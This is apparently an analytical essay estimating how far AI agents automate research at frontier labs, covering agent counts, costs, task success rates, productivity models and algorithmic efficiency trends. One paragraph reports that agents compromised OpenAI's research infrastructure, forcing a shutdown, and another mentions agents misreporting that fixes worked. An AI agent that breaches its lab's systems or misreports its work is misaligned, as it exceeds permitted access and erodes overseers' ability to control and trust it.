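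A lab can exceed those rates for a while by giving its research agents a larger share of its chips. Suppose OpenAI's capacity grows in line with Epoch AI's global figure and each hour of agent time needs the same amount of it. By May 2027 its capacity would be about 2.5 times October's level, so the research agents' share would have to rise 3.5-fold for their running time to rise 8.6-fold. That would be easy if they used 2 percent of capacity in October, since they would need only 7 percent. If they used 20 percent, they would need 70 percent, which would leave little for customers. The share in October therefore matters more than the exact doubling time, but it can't be calculated from the figures above. If the share stayed fixed, a 2,000-person lab would reach 100,000 in March 2028, just after the forecast's window closes.

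Limited human attention may also restrict how many agents people run. Wilmers and colleagues called attention the bottleneck for agent output at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to track their agents and by spending time monitoring automated pipelines. A researcher who already can't keep up with six agents has little reason to start forty more, unless she trusts them enough not to read most of what they write.

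Some people do, at least for certain kinds of work. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, created OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes how he ran 100 of OpenAI's Codex agents at once for 30 days. They reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security holes, merged duplicate bug reports, wrote fixes and attended meetings for a team of three people. If the agents never stopped, that comes to about 100 eight-hour agent-workdays per person per day, twice the ratio that a 2,000-person lab needs to reach 100,000. Steinberger's case shows that a ratio of 49 is possible when the work arrives as thousands of small, separate items. Some research work is like that, such as checking code or testing many settings of one experiment, but there probably isn't enough of it to fill 49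 shifts a day for every researcher at OpenAI.

Safety problems could interrupt the growth without warning. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that hosts its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused some training for two weeks and brought the service back with many more restrictions. Agent work still rose to 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August, but a worse incident might stop the growth, particularly if OpenAI decided that people had to approve more of what agents do.

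The measure might also become less informative. OpenAI found that agents were doing more monitoring of training runs, among other tasks. An agent that checks a run every few minutes for 12 hours overnight could log 1.5 agent-workdays if OpenAI counts the time it spends waiting. If much of the growth comes from jobs like this, OpenAI could reach 100,000 agent-workdays with less compute than the costs below suggest, while getting less research done.

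### Why the median doesn't give a total

OpenAI's total spending on agents was certainly higher than the median multiplied by the number of researchers, which for 2,000 researchers in August is 2,000 × $600, or $1.2 million a day. The median is what the person in the middle of the ranking uses, so it would stay the same if everyone above her doubled their spending.

The 90th percentile shows how much the calculation misses. At least a tenth of researchers used $7,000 or more a day, and another four tenths used between $600 and $7,000. Even if each person used the smallest amount possible for her group, and the bottom half used nothing at all, the average would be:

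0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

The true total for 2,000 researchers was therefore at least $1.9 million a day and could have been several times that. There is no way to calculate an upper limit, because a few of the heaviest users could account for most of the spending. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the top researchers in OpenAI's November data had daily usage worth up to $23,000, nearly ten times the median of $2,400.

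Dividing the $940 by August's 3.1 agent-workdays gives at least $303 for eight hours of agent time at list prices. The October figure was probably higher. If everyone's spending quadrupled, as the median researcher's did, the October minimum would be about $660.

### What 100,000 agents would cost

Steinberger's bill gives an independent estimate of the cost of running an agent. His 100 agents used $1.3 million worth of tokens in 30 days, or $13,000 each, which OpenAI paid for. Without the faster, more expensive mode he used, the bill would have been about $300,000, or $3,000 per agent. Eight hours of running time therefore cost $144 per agent in the faster mode and would have cost $33 without it.

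Having "100,000 agents" could mean that a lab logs 100,000 agent-workdays every day, which takes about 33,000 agents running continuously. It could also mean that the lab keeps 100,000 agents running day and night, which costs three times as much.

| Cost of eight agent-hours, at list prices | 100,000 agent-workdays a day | 100,000 agents around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| $33 (Steinberger, normal speed) | $1.2 billion a year | $3.6 billion a year |
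| $144 (Steinberger, fast mode) | $5.2 billion a year | $15.6 billion a year |
| $303 (minimum for OpenAI's researchers in August) | $11 billion a year | $33 billion a year |

These amounts are large but not absurd for a frontier lab. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Running 100,000 agents around the clock would cost 9 percent of that yearly amount at Steinberger's normal speed, and more than 80 percent at the August minimum for OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. If that trend held and prices didn't change, the shares would fall to about 2 and 21 percent by late 2027.

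Mink pointed out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI's figures don't reveal its internal cost, which should be lower than list prices if it makes a profit on each token. But monitoring the agents adds roughly 20 percent to the compute they use. None of these figures include the agents' experiments, and an agent that starts a small training run may use far more compute on the run than on its own thinking.

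List prices are still a sensible measure of cost when chips are scarce. If OpenAI uses an hour of computing on a research agent when it could have sold that hour to a customer, it loses the revenue from the sale, whatever it pays for electricity. When the chips would otherwise sit idle, such as late at night, the agent costs very little. A lab with uneven customer demand could therefore run many research agents cheaply, but only during quiet hours, and it might have to stop them when demand rose again.

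Labs already have to decide how much compute customers' agents may use. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, OpenAI let people run OpenClaw through a $23 monthly subscription, while Anthropic barred subscribers from using it because it had concluded that flat fees could not cover agents that made thousands of requests a day. A lab that restricts customers' agents for this reason will also notice how much its own agents cost to run.

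Agents also have to compete with training for chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent the following week. Researchers quickly used the chips for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI's researchers have other projects ready when chips come free, and a plan to run 100,000 agents would have to compete with all of those projects.

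### How many chips would they need?

Steinberger's agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. A hundred agents running for 30 days add up to about 259 million agent-seconds, so each agent used around 2,300 tokens a second, which is faster than any agent writes. Each one made a request about every 34 seconds, and the average request contained 79,000 tokens. Most of those tokens must have been text that the agent had already read or written, since a model has to process the history of a task each time it decides on the next step. Computers can store and reuse much of this processing, so those tokens take far less computation to process than new ones.

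At the same rate, 100,000 agents would use about 233 million tokens a second. The number of chips needed depends on the model's size, the type of chip and how much of the text can be reused. The lab would need about 23,000 chips if each handled 10,000 tokens a second of this mixture, or about 233,000 if each handled only 1,000. Both throughputs are assumptions, chosen to show the range.

The largest companies could obtain even the higher number, 233,000 chips. Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But 233,000 is comparable to the "hundreds of thousands" of Blackwell chips that Ball had expected each lab to have soon, so the agents could use most of those chips before running any experiments.

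At Steinberger's fast-mode price, running an agent all year costs $156,000. Anthropic's entire $40 billion compute budget would pay for about 256,000 such agents. A tenth of the budget would pay for 26,000, or for 111,000 at normal speed. By late 2026, then, a lab could already afford to run 100,000 cheap agents day and night with a tenth of its compute spending. Running that many agents as expensive as the ones OpenAI's researchers were using would take several times that share.

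## How much of a researcher's work can an agent do?

Eight hours of agent time cost at least $303 at list prices in OpenAI's research organization in August 2026, but the value of those hours depends on the job. In October, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. They were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing some kinds of software, and people still decided what to research. Estimates of how much agents multiply a researcher's output range from less than two times to about four times, and none comes from a controlled experiment.

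### How often agents succeed on their own

OpenAI sorts the tasks that researchers give to agents by how long a person would probably need for them. The Rundown AI and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) both reported the share that agents finished without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
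| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had described its method in September, with earlier results for January to July. It used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. That probably makes the agents look better than they are. Fixing a crashing program has a clear outcome, but finding out why a new model is worse at chemistry may not, and it is probably harder for an agent. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so these details may have changed.

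In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition of an automated intern, which works "under human direction". An intervention could be a one-line hint or an hour of debugging, so the count doesn't show how much time people spent helping.

The October rates are at least double those of March, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so some of the rise may not come from better agents. For example, if an agent succeeds at 70 percent of debugging tasks and 20 percent of design tasks, a researcher who gives it equal numbers of each sees a success rate of 45 percent. If she then gives it four debugging tasks for every design task, the rate rises to 60 percent with the same agent.

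The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so agents in October may have had harder tasks than agents in March. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this difference in difficulty.

Agents did better on the longer tasks than a simple calculation would predict. A six-hour task is roughly two three-hour tasks in a row. If an agent had a 46 percent chance of completing each half, and failing either half meant failing the task, it would finish 21 percent of six-hour tasks. In October, agents finished 35 percent of tasks lasting four to eight hours. For March, the same calculation gives 5 percent, but the actual figure was 13 percent. Either agents recover from many of their mistakes, or researchers choose carefully which long tasks to give them.

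Longer tasks can also save more time, despite their lower success rate. At October's success rates, an attempt at a three-hour task saves an average of 1.4 hours of human work, and an attempt at a six-hour task saves 2.1 hours. At March's rates, the savings were about 0.7 and 0.8 hours. The researcher has to subtract the time she spends writing instructions and checking the result. If that takes an hour per task, delegating either task would have lost her time in March. In October, it would have saved her more than 20 minutes on the three-hour task and more than an hour on the six-hour task.

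This treats a failed attempt as worthless, though half-finished work may give the researcher a head start. It also assumes that she notices every failure. Still, it suggests why agent use might increase quite suddenly, because a moderate rise in the success rate can be enough to make delegation save time instead of wasting it.

### Watching training runs and writing software

Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

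In its summary of Udinmwen's article, TechRadar used the lower figure to claim that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". That overstates the failure rate, because the 75 percent includes tasks that an agent completed after a person helped.

Ball's case relied on research being largely software engineering and on models being good at it. But software engineering covers jobs of very different difficulty, so an agent's skill at one is weak evidence about its skill at another. Agents did badly at writing programs for serving a model, which have to be fast as well as correct and work across many chips at once. Mistakes in these programs may show up only under heavy traffic. By contrast, monitoring a training run mostly means comparing measurements with what they should be, which an agent can do over and over.

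Watching training runs, the task that agents do best, may also save the least human time per hour of running time. Without an agent, a researcher might check a run six times in an eight-hour day, for five minutes each time. An agent that watches it all day saves her half an hour, plus whatever losses it prevents by catching a fault early, which could be substantial if the run is large. An agent that writes a difficult program in one hour might save her two days. OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in October include both kinds of work, so they can't be converted to human workdays at a fixed rate.

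The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI staff interviewed by the company criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", a term for plausible-looking material of little value. Slop is a particular problem in research because somebody has to read it to find out that it is worthless. A researcher can often see at once that a program has crashed, but she may need an hour to discover that a neat four-page analysis compared the wrong two models.

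### What Claude "led" at Anthropic

Success rates describe only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. In September 2026, Anthropic tried to cover the whole job in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By the paper's index, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, the month of Ball's essay.

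"Led" means that Claude reached level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, where a person only makes a general request and supervises. For example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude did not reach level 5, full autonomy, in any of the work Anthropic measured. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large chunks of a task.

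*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was.

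Anthropic weighted the tasks by human working time, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. This is much better than counting tasks equally. It would be better still if people had done all the rating, because two copies of Claude may share the same blind spots, such as believing an agent's mistaken report that its fix had worked.

The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent also makes the change in the work look more sudden than it was. Suppose an engineer has been asking Claude for each piece of a program and fitting the pieces together herself. Claude improves a little, and she starts asking for the whole program and checking the result. The task moves from level 3 to level 4, and all its hours now count as work that Claude leads, even if her day is only slightly shorter. If many tasks are just short of level 4, a small improvement in the model can move a lot of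 them there within months.

Anthropic's 26 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent measure different things, so they don't show that either lab is ahead. An agent could succeed at every task it receives and still lead a small share of the research if people keep the rest.

### The ceiling set by the remaining human work

Even very fast agents can't speed up a job beyond the limit set by the parts they leave unchanged. Suppose a project takes a researcher five days, and agents can take over four of them. If agents do those four days' work in no time at all, the project still takes one day, so it goes at most five times faster. In general, if people still do a share *h* of the original work at the old speed, and agents make the rest *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

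1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

| Speed-up of the automated part | A fifth of the work stays human | Half of the work stays human |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 4.8-fold | 2-fold |
| Unlimited | 5-fold | 2-fold |

Most of the time saved comes from the first 10-fold speed-up of the automated part, which cuts the five-day project to 1.4 days. A 100-fold speed-up cuts it to 1.04 days. If each project needs one day of the researcher's own attention, she can finish at most five in a working week, however many agents she has.

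The human part also takes up a growing share of her time. If the other four days of work go ten times faster, her one day is 71 percent of the new total. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a larger share of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

The formula gives a modest overall speedup of 1.35 times for Anthropic's index, assuming that the 26 percent of work Claude led took people no time and nothing else changed. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helped with most of the other 74 percent, or lower, because people still had to supervise the work it led.

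The ceiling holds only if the human part of the work stays the same. Agents could shorten that part too, for instance by summarizing results so that a decision takes ten minutes instead of an hour. Researchers may also reorganize their work to do more of what agents have made easy. Before agents, someone with three ideas might have thought hard about which one to test. If writing the code now takes almost no effort, she can test all three, provided she has enough chips.

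### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures on code show why it matters whether researchers change how they work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code its engineers merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. The typical engineer merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

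Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked how much more research this implied. He pointed out that the eightfold figure is an average across contributors, so it may not describe the median engineer. The average had been 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

If coding was half of a researcher's job and each project needed the same mix of coding and other work, agents could at most double her output. She would then need only twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa concluded that either much of the new code is worth very little, or researchers are using extra code in place of some of their other work.

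Kwa's simplest model allows for that replacement. It treats research output as the product of two inputs:

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents reflect the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Each extra line adds less to output than the one before, and the code has to double for every 41 percent increase in output.

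The overall gain depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers should spend less of their time coding. At 17 percent of their time, they would have to code about 23 times as fast as before to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they should spend more time on it, and at 83 percent they would need to be only about five times as fast. Kwa's equations give an overall gain within a few percent of 2.8 in both cases, because a huge speed-up of a small activity adds about as much as a moderate speed-up of a large one.

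The weak point is that eight times as many lines might be much less than eight times as much useful code, for several reasons Kwa discussed. AI tends to write more lines for the same function. Among ten developers in METR's 2025 experiment, finished tasks contained an estimated 1.83 times as many new lines when AI was allowed, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, which the simple model converts to a gain of 2.1.

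People also use agents to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate experiment dashboard that three people will look at. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought that adjusting for longer code and low-value code might reduce the eightfold rise to about 2.5-fold, which would imply a gain of 1.6. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write more code because it has become fun, the extra lines may not lead to more research.

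Kwa's central estimate after considering these problems was about 2.5. It covers only coding agents, so including AI's help with other tasks would raise it. But nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of the new code mattered. A gain of about 2 seems easier to defend than 2.8, because measurements show that AI writes longer code, and the correction for this is quite large.

Making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up AI research as a whole by less than that, since experiments also need compute. Kwa cited a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives an overall speedup of about 1.8 times. This may explain why Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress.

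### What staff think agents are worth

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated roughly four times as much output, The Next Web reported. To keep the agents, the median respondent in OpenAI's survey of 101 people would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount or, according to EconoTimes, 30 percent of its compute.

OpenAI's researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their compute to keep the same agents, which suggests that they feel the shortage of chips more than the shortage of people. Agents also run on chips, so adding more of them uses up compute that the researchers value highly.

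Placed next to Kwa's estimates, the staff surveys differ widely:

| Evidence | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of Anthropic's research staff | About 4× | People's guesses about output |
| Kwa's simplest model | 2.8× | Research output per person at Anthropic |
| The same model, corrected for longer code | 2.1× | Research output per person at Anthropic |
| Survey of OpenAI staff | 1.7× | Team size that would make up for having no agents |

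The 1.7 in the last row is 100 ÷ 60, since giving up 40 percent of headcount leaves 60 percent. This estimate is even lower than it looks, because making everyone 1.7 times as fast is usually better than hiring 1.7 times as many people. A larger team has to spend more time on coordination, and some steps have to wait for others regardless of team size. The answers may also reflect loyalty to the colleagues respondents would be giving up.

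In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much, which is good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. Someone who believes a ten-hour task took eight hours when it took twelve overestimates her speed by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce Anthropic's fourfold estimate to about 2.7. The error need not be the same with better models and more experienced users, but it could plausibly be that large.

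The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since METR's newer data suggest that AI does speed developers up. But those data are unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some who did join held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would cut two of them from a day to an hour each. If she keeps those two out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI, the study covers only the other eight, and the measured speedup is too low.

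METR was just as critical of the survey of 16 employees behind Anthropic's cautious judgment of its model in February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of them, and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. These objections apply with nearly as much force to polls of 101 or 130 people, because a larger sample reduces random error but not errors that respondents share.

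### Who has the ideas?

Ball's most important concession in February was that models were poor at coming up with research ideas. If that remained true, agents could test ideas only as fast as people supplied them, which would limit the whole process.

OpenAI's November interviews suggest that the human edge in ideas held at first and then began to weaken. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that the human edge would last.

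This goes further than the "minor" ideas from GPT-5.2 Pro that Pachocki had described earlier in the year. But "helped generate" could mean that Codex proposed a new training method, or that it ran an analysis a researcher requested and found a pattern that she recognized as important. In the second case, Codex would have contributed to the insight without choosing the question. The interviews also covered only a sample of the ideas behind each model.

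OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a small share of its agents' output, which could mean that agents are bad at planning or that researchers prefer to do it themselves.

Someone would also have to check the large number of ideas that AI generated, a problem OpenAI has already encountered in mathematics. On October 6, it released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many proofs that a computer can verify. The Rundown AI found that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it or running a proof checker, but a lab has to train models with a new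 method to find out whether it works. Even then, a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

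## How much faster did Ball expect AI progress to become?

Ball never gave a single figure for how much faster AI would improve overall. Making each researcher two or three times as productive would not necessarily speed up AI progress by the same factor. He gave several possibilities for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a lab gets from a fixed amount of compute. Expressed as growth rates, they range from about 1.1 to 2.7 times the pace he assumed for labs without automation. He predicted that AI would progress faster in 2026 than in any earlier year.

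### Faster progress or a different kind of AI

Automated research could speed up AI progress while the technology stays much the same. Ball compared this to a bystander watching one Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and then another at 300. The people inside would feel a huge difference, but the bystander might just see two very fast cars. A model might likewise come out in August instead of December, and most of its users would not know it was early.

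Ball thought AI was already improving too fast for most people to keep track, so the public and policymakers might miss even a dramatic acceleration. Pundits would then say that research automation had been another empty promise. He called this the bearish scenario, although AI would be improving faster than ever.

In Ball's other scenario, AI systems would make the main advances themselves, and these could change what AI is as well as how quickly it improves. He compares this to the second Bugatti learning to fly. Its drivers can explain how it did so, but they did not design or connect the parts. The car then works out how to cut its own price by 99 percent and starts looking for a way to work underwater. Ball said nobody knew which scenario was closer to the truth. Nearly all the numbers in his essay concern faster progress of the familiar kind.

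### A lab with 1,000 researchers

Ball expected agents to help both groups in his imagined lab of 1,000 people. In that lab, 800 staff look for gains from existing methods, and 200 investigate new paradigms, meaning basic changes in how models learn or what they learn from.

Agents would let the 800 search for far more improvements. Someone who can test three changes to the training data in a week might be able to test thirty. How much this helps depends on how many good changes the staff have missed. There may be many that nobody has had time to look for, or the staff may have already found most of the practical ones.

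The 200 could explore new directions much faster than before, but Ball found it harder to judge how much they would gain. That would depend on how good their ideas were, how many directions remained, and whether those directions needed new data from the physical world. For example, enough data on human perception might make it possible to train robots to do all physical labor, but automated researchers could not collect it. Still, he thought it would be strange if the 200 made no meaningful gains.

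He gave no figures for new paradigms, which leaves a large gap in his account. One recent paradigm is training reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Anson Ho, cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved about as much on science and math tests as they would have with ten times the training compute. If efficiency normally rises fourfold a year, the 800 would need about 20 months to match that. One success among the 200 could therefore matter more than a moderate speed-up in everyone else's work.

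### Where "400 percent" comes from

Ball credited Dario Amodei with saying that labs achieve "something like 400% efficiency improvements per year". The figure comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei's January 29, 2025 essay about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in which he wrote, "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year".

The unit is what Amodei calls a compute multiplier. An innovation with a multiplier of 2 lets a lab reach, for example, a score of 40 percent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, and a multiplier of 4 lowers the cost to $2.5 million. Fourfold a year means that a lab needs a quarter of the compute it needed a year earlier to get the same result. Strictly, an improvement of 400 percent would be fivefold, but Ball explained that he meant four times.

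His explanation that the same compute yields a model "4 times better" is more misleading. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a fourfold increase adds about 12. A lab that kept spending $10 million would go from 40 percent to 52 percent after a year of efficiency gains, which is a big improvement but far less than four times as many tasks.

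A fourfold gain can come from two innovations with multipliers of 2, or from about eight with multipliers of 1.2. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, which are often small and only occasionally as large as 10. This fits Ball's description of research as mostly a grind.

Amodei's figure of 4-fold a year is a weak basis for precise calculations. It was a guess, it was a year old when Ball used it, and it may include better chips as well as better software. Amodei started from an estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which his team published in 2020, and said that progress had probably sped up since. The 1.68-fold rate is a doubling every 16 months, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) attributes to a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured progress in image recognition. Amodei also noted that the 2020 estimate left out hardware.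 *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. If Amodei's figure includes that improvement, software accounts for only about 2.7-fold a year.

### What Ball's percentages mean as growth rates

Ball took fourfold a year as the pace of human-driven research and considered how automation might change it:

| Case | Ball's figure | Efficiency gain in a year | Doubling time | Pace compared with today's |
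|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, without automation | 400% | 4× | 6 months | 1× |
| Ten times the researchers, with gains to match | 4,000% | 40× | 2.3 months | 2.7× |
| Automation doubles the yearly figure | 800% | 8× | 4 months | 1.5× |
| Automation adds a fifth to it | 480% | 4.8× | 5.3 months | 1.1× |
| Labs find the same gains sooner | None | The same total in the end | Shorter, until the gains run out | Faster, then slower |

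Doubling the yearly figure makes progress less than twice as fast, because efficiency gains compound. A lab whose efficiency rises fourfold a year doubles it twice. At twice that pace, it would double it four times, a 16-fold rise. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so Ball's "double" case is progress at one and a half times the old pace. Similarly, progress that was 20 percent faster would raise efficiency 5.3-fold a year, while adding 20 percent to the yearly figure gives 4.8-fold.

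Ball described the 4,000 percent case as one in which efficiency gains "scale cleanly" with the number of researchers. But if ten times as many researchers found ten times as many improvements of the same size, efficiency would quadruple ten times in a year, a rise of about a million-fold (4^10). His 40-fold figure already implies that most of the extra effort is lost, and he still thought a gain that large was unlikely.

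Experiments provide good evidence that improvements overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested common changes to language models one at a time and then together. If the separate gains had multiplied, the final model would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. A lab that found ten times as many tweaks would probably lose some of their value in the same way. But Ball's forecast implies more than ten times the workforce. Growing from 5,000 to 100,000 workers would be a 20-fold increase, and he didn't say what efficiency gain that would bring.

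In the most pessimistic case, agents only help labs find the same gains sooner, but progress could still be very fast for a while. Suppose only a 16-fold efficiency gain remains, and people would have taken two years to find it. If agents find all of it in one year, efficiency doubles every three months during that year, faster than in the 800 percent case, and then stops improving. By the end of the second year, the lab's methods are no better than they would have been without agents, though it has been able to use those methods for longer. One very fast year therefore wouldn't show that the acceleration could last.

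Researchers have already found some of the easy gains. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which researchers can discover only once. But nobody can count the gains that remain, so it's hard to say how close AI research is to running out of them.

None of these cases comes close to the flying car. Cutting the price of a given ability by 99 percent requires a hundredfold gain in efficiency. That would take 3.3 years if efficiency grew fourfold a year, and about 15 months even if it grew 40-fold.

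### Does ten times the compute buy another nine?

Ball's sceptics point to diminishing returns, which he explained with the same car. He wrote that going from 200 to 250 miles per hour takes about twice as much energy as going from 100 to 150. That is roughly right (the ratio is 1.8, ignoring air resistance), but his description of diminishing returns in AI is wrong. He wrote that each tenfold increase in compute adds a "nine" of reliability, taking a model from 90 percent to 99 percent and then to 99.9 percent. This would mean that the error rate falls to a tenth whenever compute rises tenfold.

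Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training, describe much smaller gains. They mostly concern loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of compute. Amodei, as Willison noted, was one of the paper's authors. A common form of the law is:

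loss = floor + k × compute^(−α)

The floor is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a lab used, k is a constant, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Ball's extra nine would require an α of 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that α is small in many experiments with language models. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 and cite other values up to 0.154. At those values, ten times the compute removes only 19 to 30 percent of the loss above the floor. If α is 0.1, removing 90 percent takes ten billion times as much compute.

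Benchmark scores are a fairer test of Ball's claim than loss, which doesn't directly measure the share of questions a model gets wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It found that ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Ten times the compute would bring it to about 20 to 1, or 95 percent.

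| Score before | After 10× compute, according to Ball | After 10× compute, at the rate Mertens and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

At this rate, going from 90 to 99 percent takes roughly a thousand times the compute. The exact figure isn't reliable, because few models in the data scored that high and some benchmark questions have faulty answers, but these problems are much too small to explain the gap between tenfold and a thousandfold. Amodei's illustration fits the data better, since a model that scores 40 percent would reach about 60 percent with ten times the compute, as he suggested.

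Ball therefore understated the sceptics' case in one respect, since compute yields fewer correct answers than he thought, and overstated it in another by calling the later improvements "miniscule". An agent that completes each step of a task correctly 99 percent of the time has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of getting through about twice as many. A gain of half a percentage point on a test can therefore mean that an agent handles jobs twice as long.

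The same estimate converts Ball's cases into test scores. If a model scores 50 percent, a successor trained a year later with the same compute but better methods would score about 62 percent with a fourfold efficiency gain. The successor would score 63 percent in Ball's 480 percent case, 67 percent in the 800 percent case and 78 percent in the 4,000 percent case. Few users would notice the difference between 62 and 67 percent, which supports Ball's point that the public could miss a real acceleration.

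### How fast were algorithms already improving?

Whether Ball's cases are realistic depends partly on whether fourfold a year was the right starting point. Epoch AI's review collected estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given ability was falling, and most were several-fold a year. One of the better-known estimates comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which merged 38 benchmarks into one scale and compared models' scores with their training compute. It estimated about sixfold a year, but its results ranged from no improvement to 50-fold, depending on which family of models it used to estimate the benefit of extra compute.

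Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving the most weight to efficiency in running a model rather than training it. The compute needed to run a model determines how many agents a lab can run on its chips. The smallest figure comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), for which Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | What it covers |
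|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Best guess for all training, including better data |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Training compute for a given benchmark ability |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5× | Not given | Methods shared across the industry |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Mainly the compute needed to run models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Not given | Reconstruction of gains from 2012 to 2023 |
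| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Public methods and data, small models only |

The figure of 3.5 for Mertens and colleagues comes from converting their 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, counting from the middle of the first period to the middle of the second.

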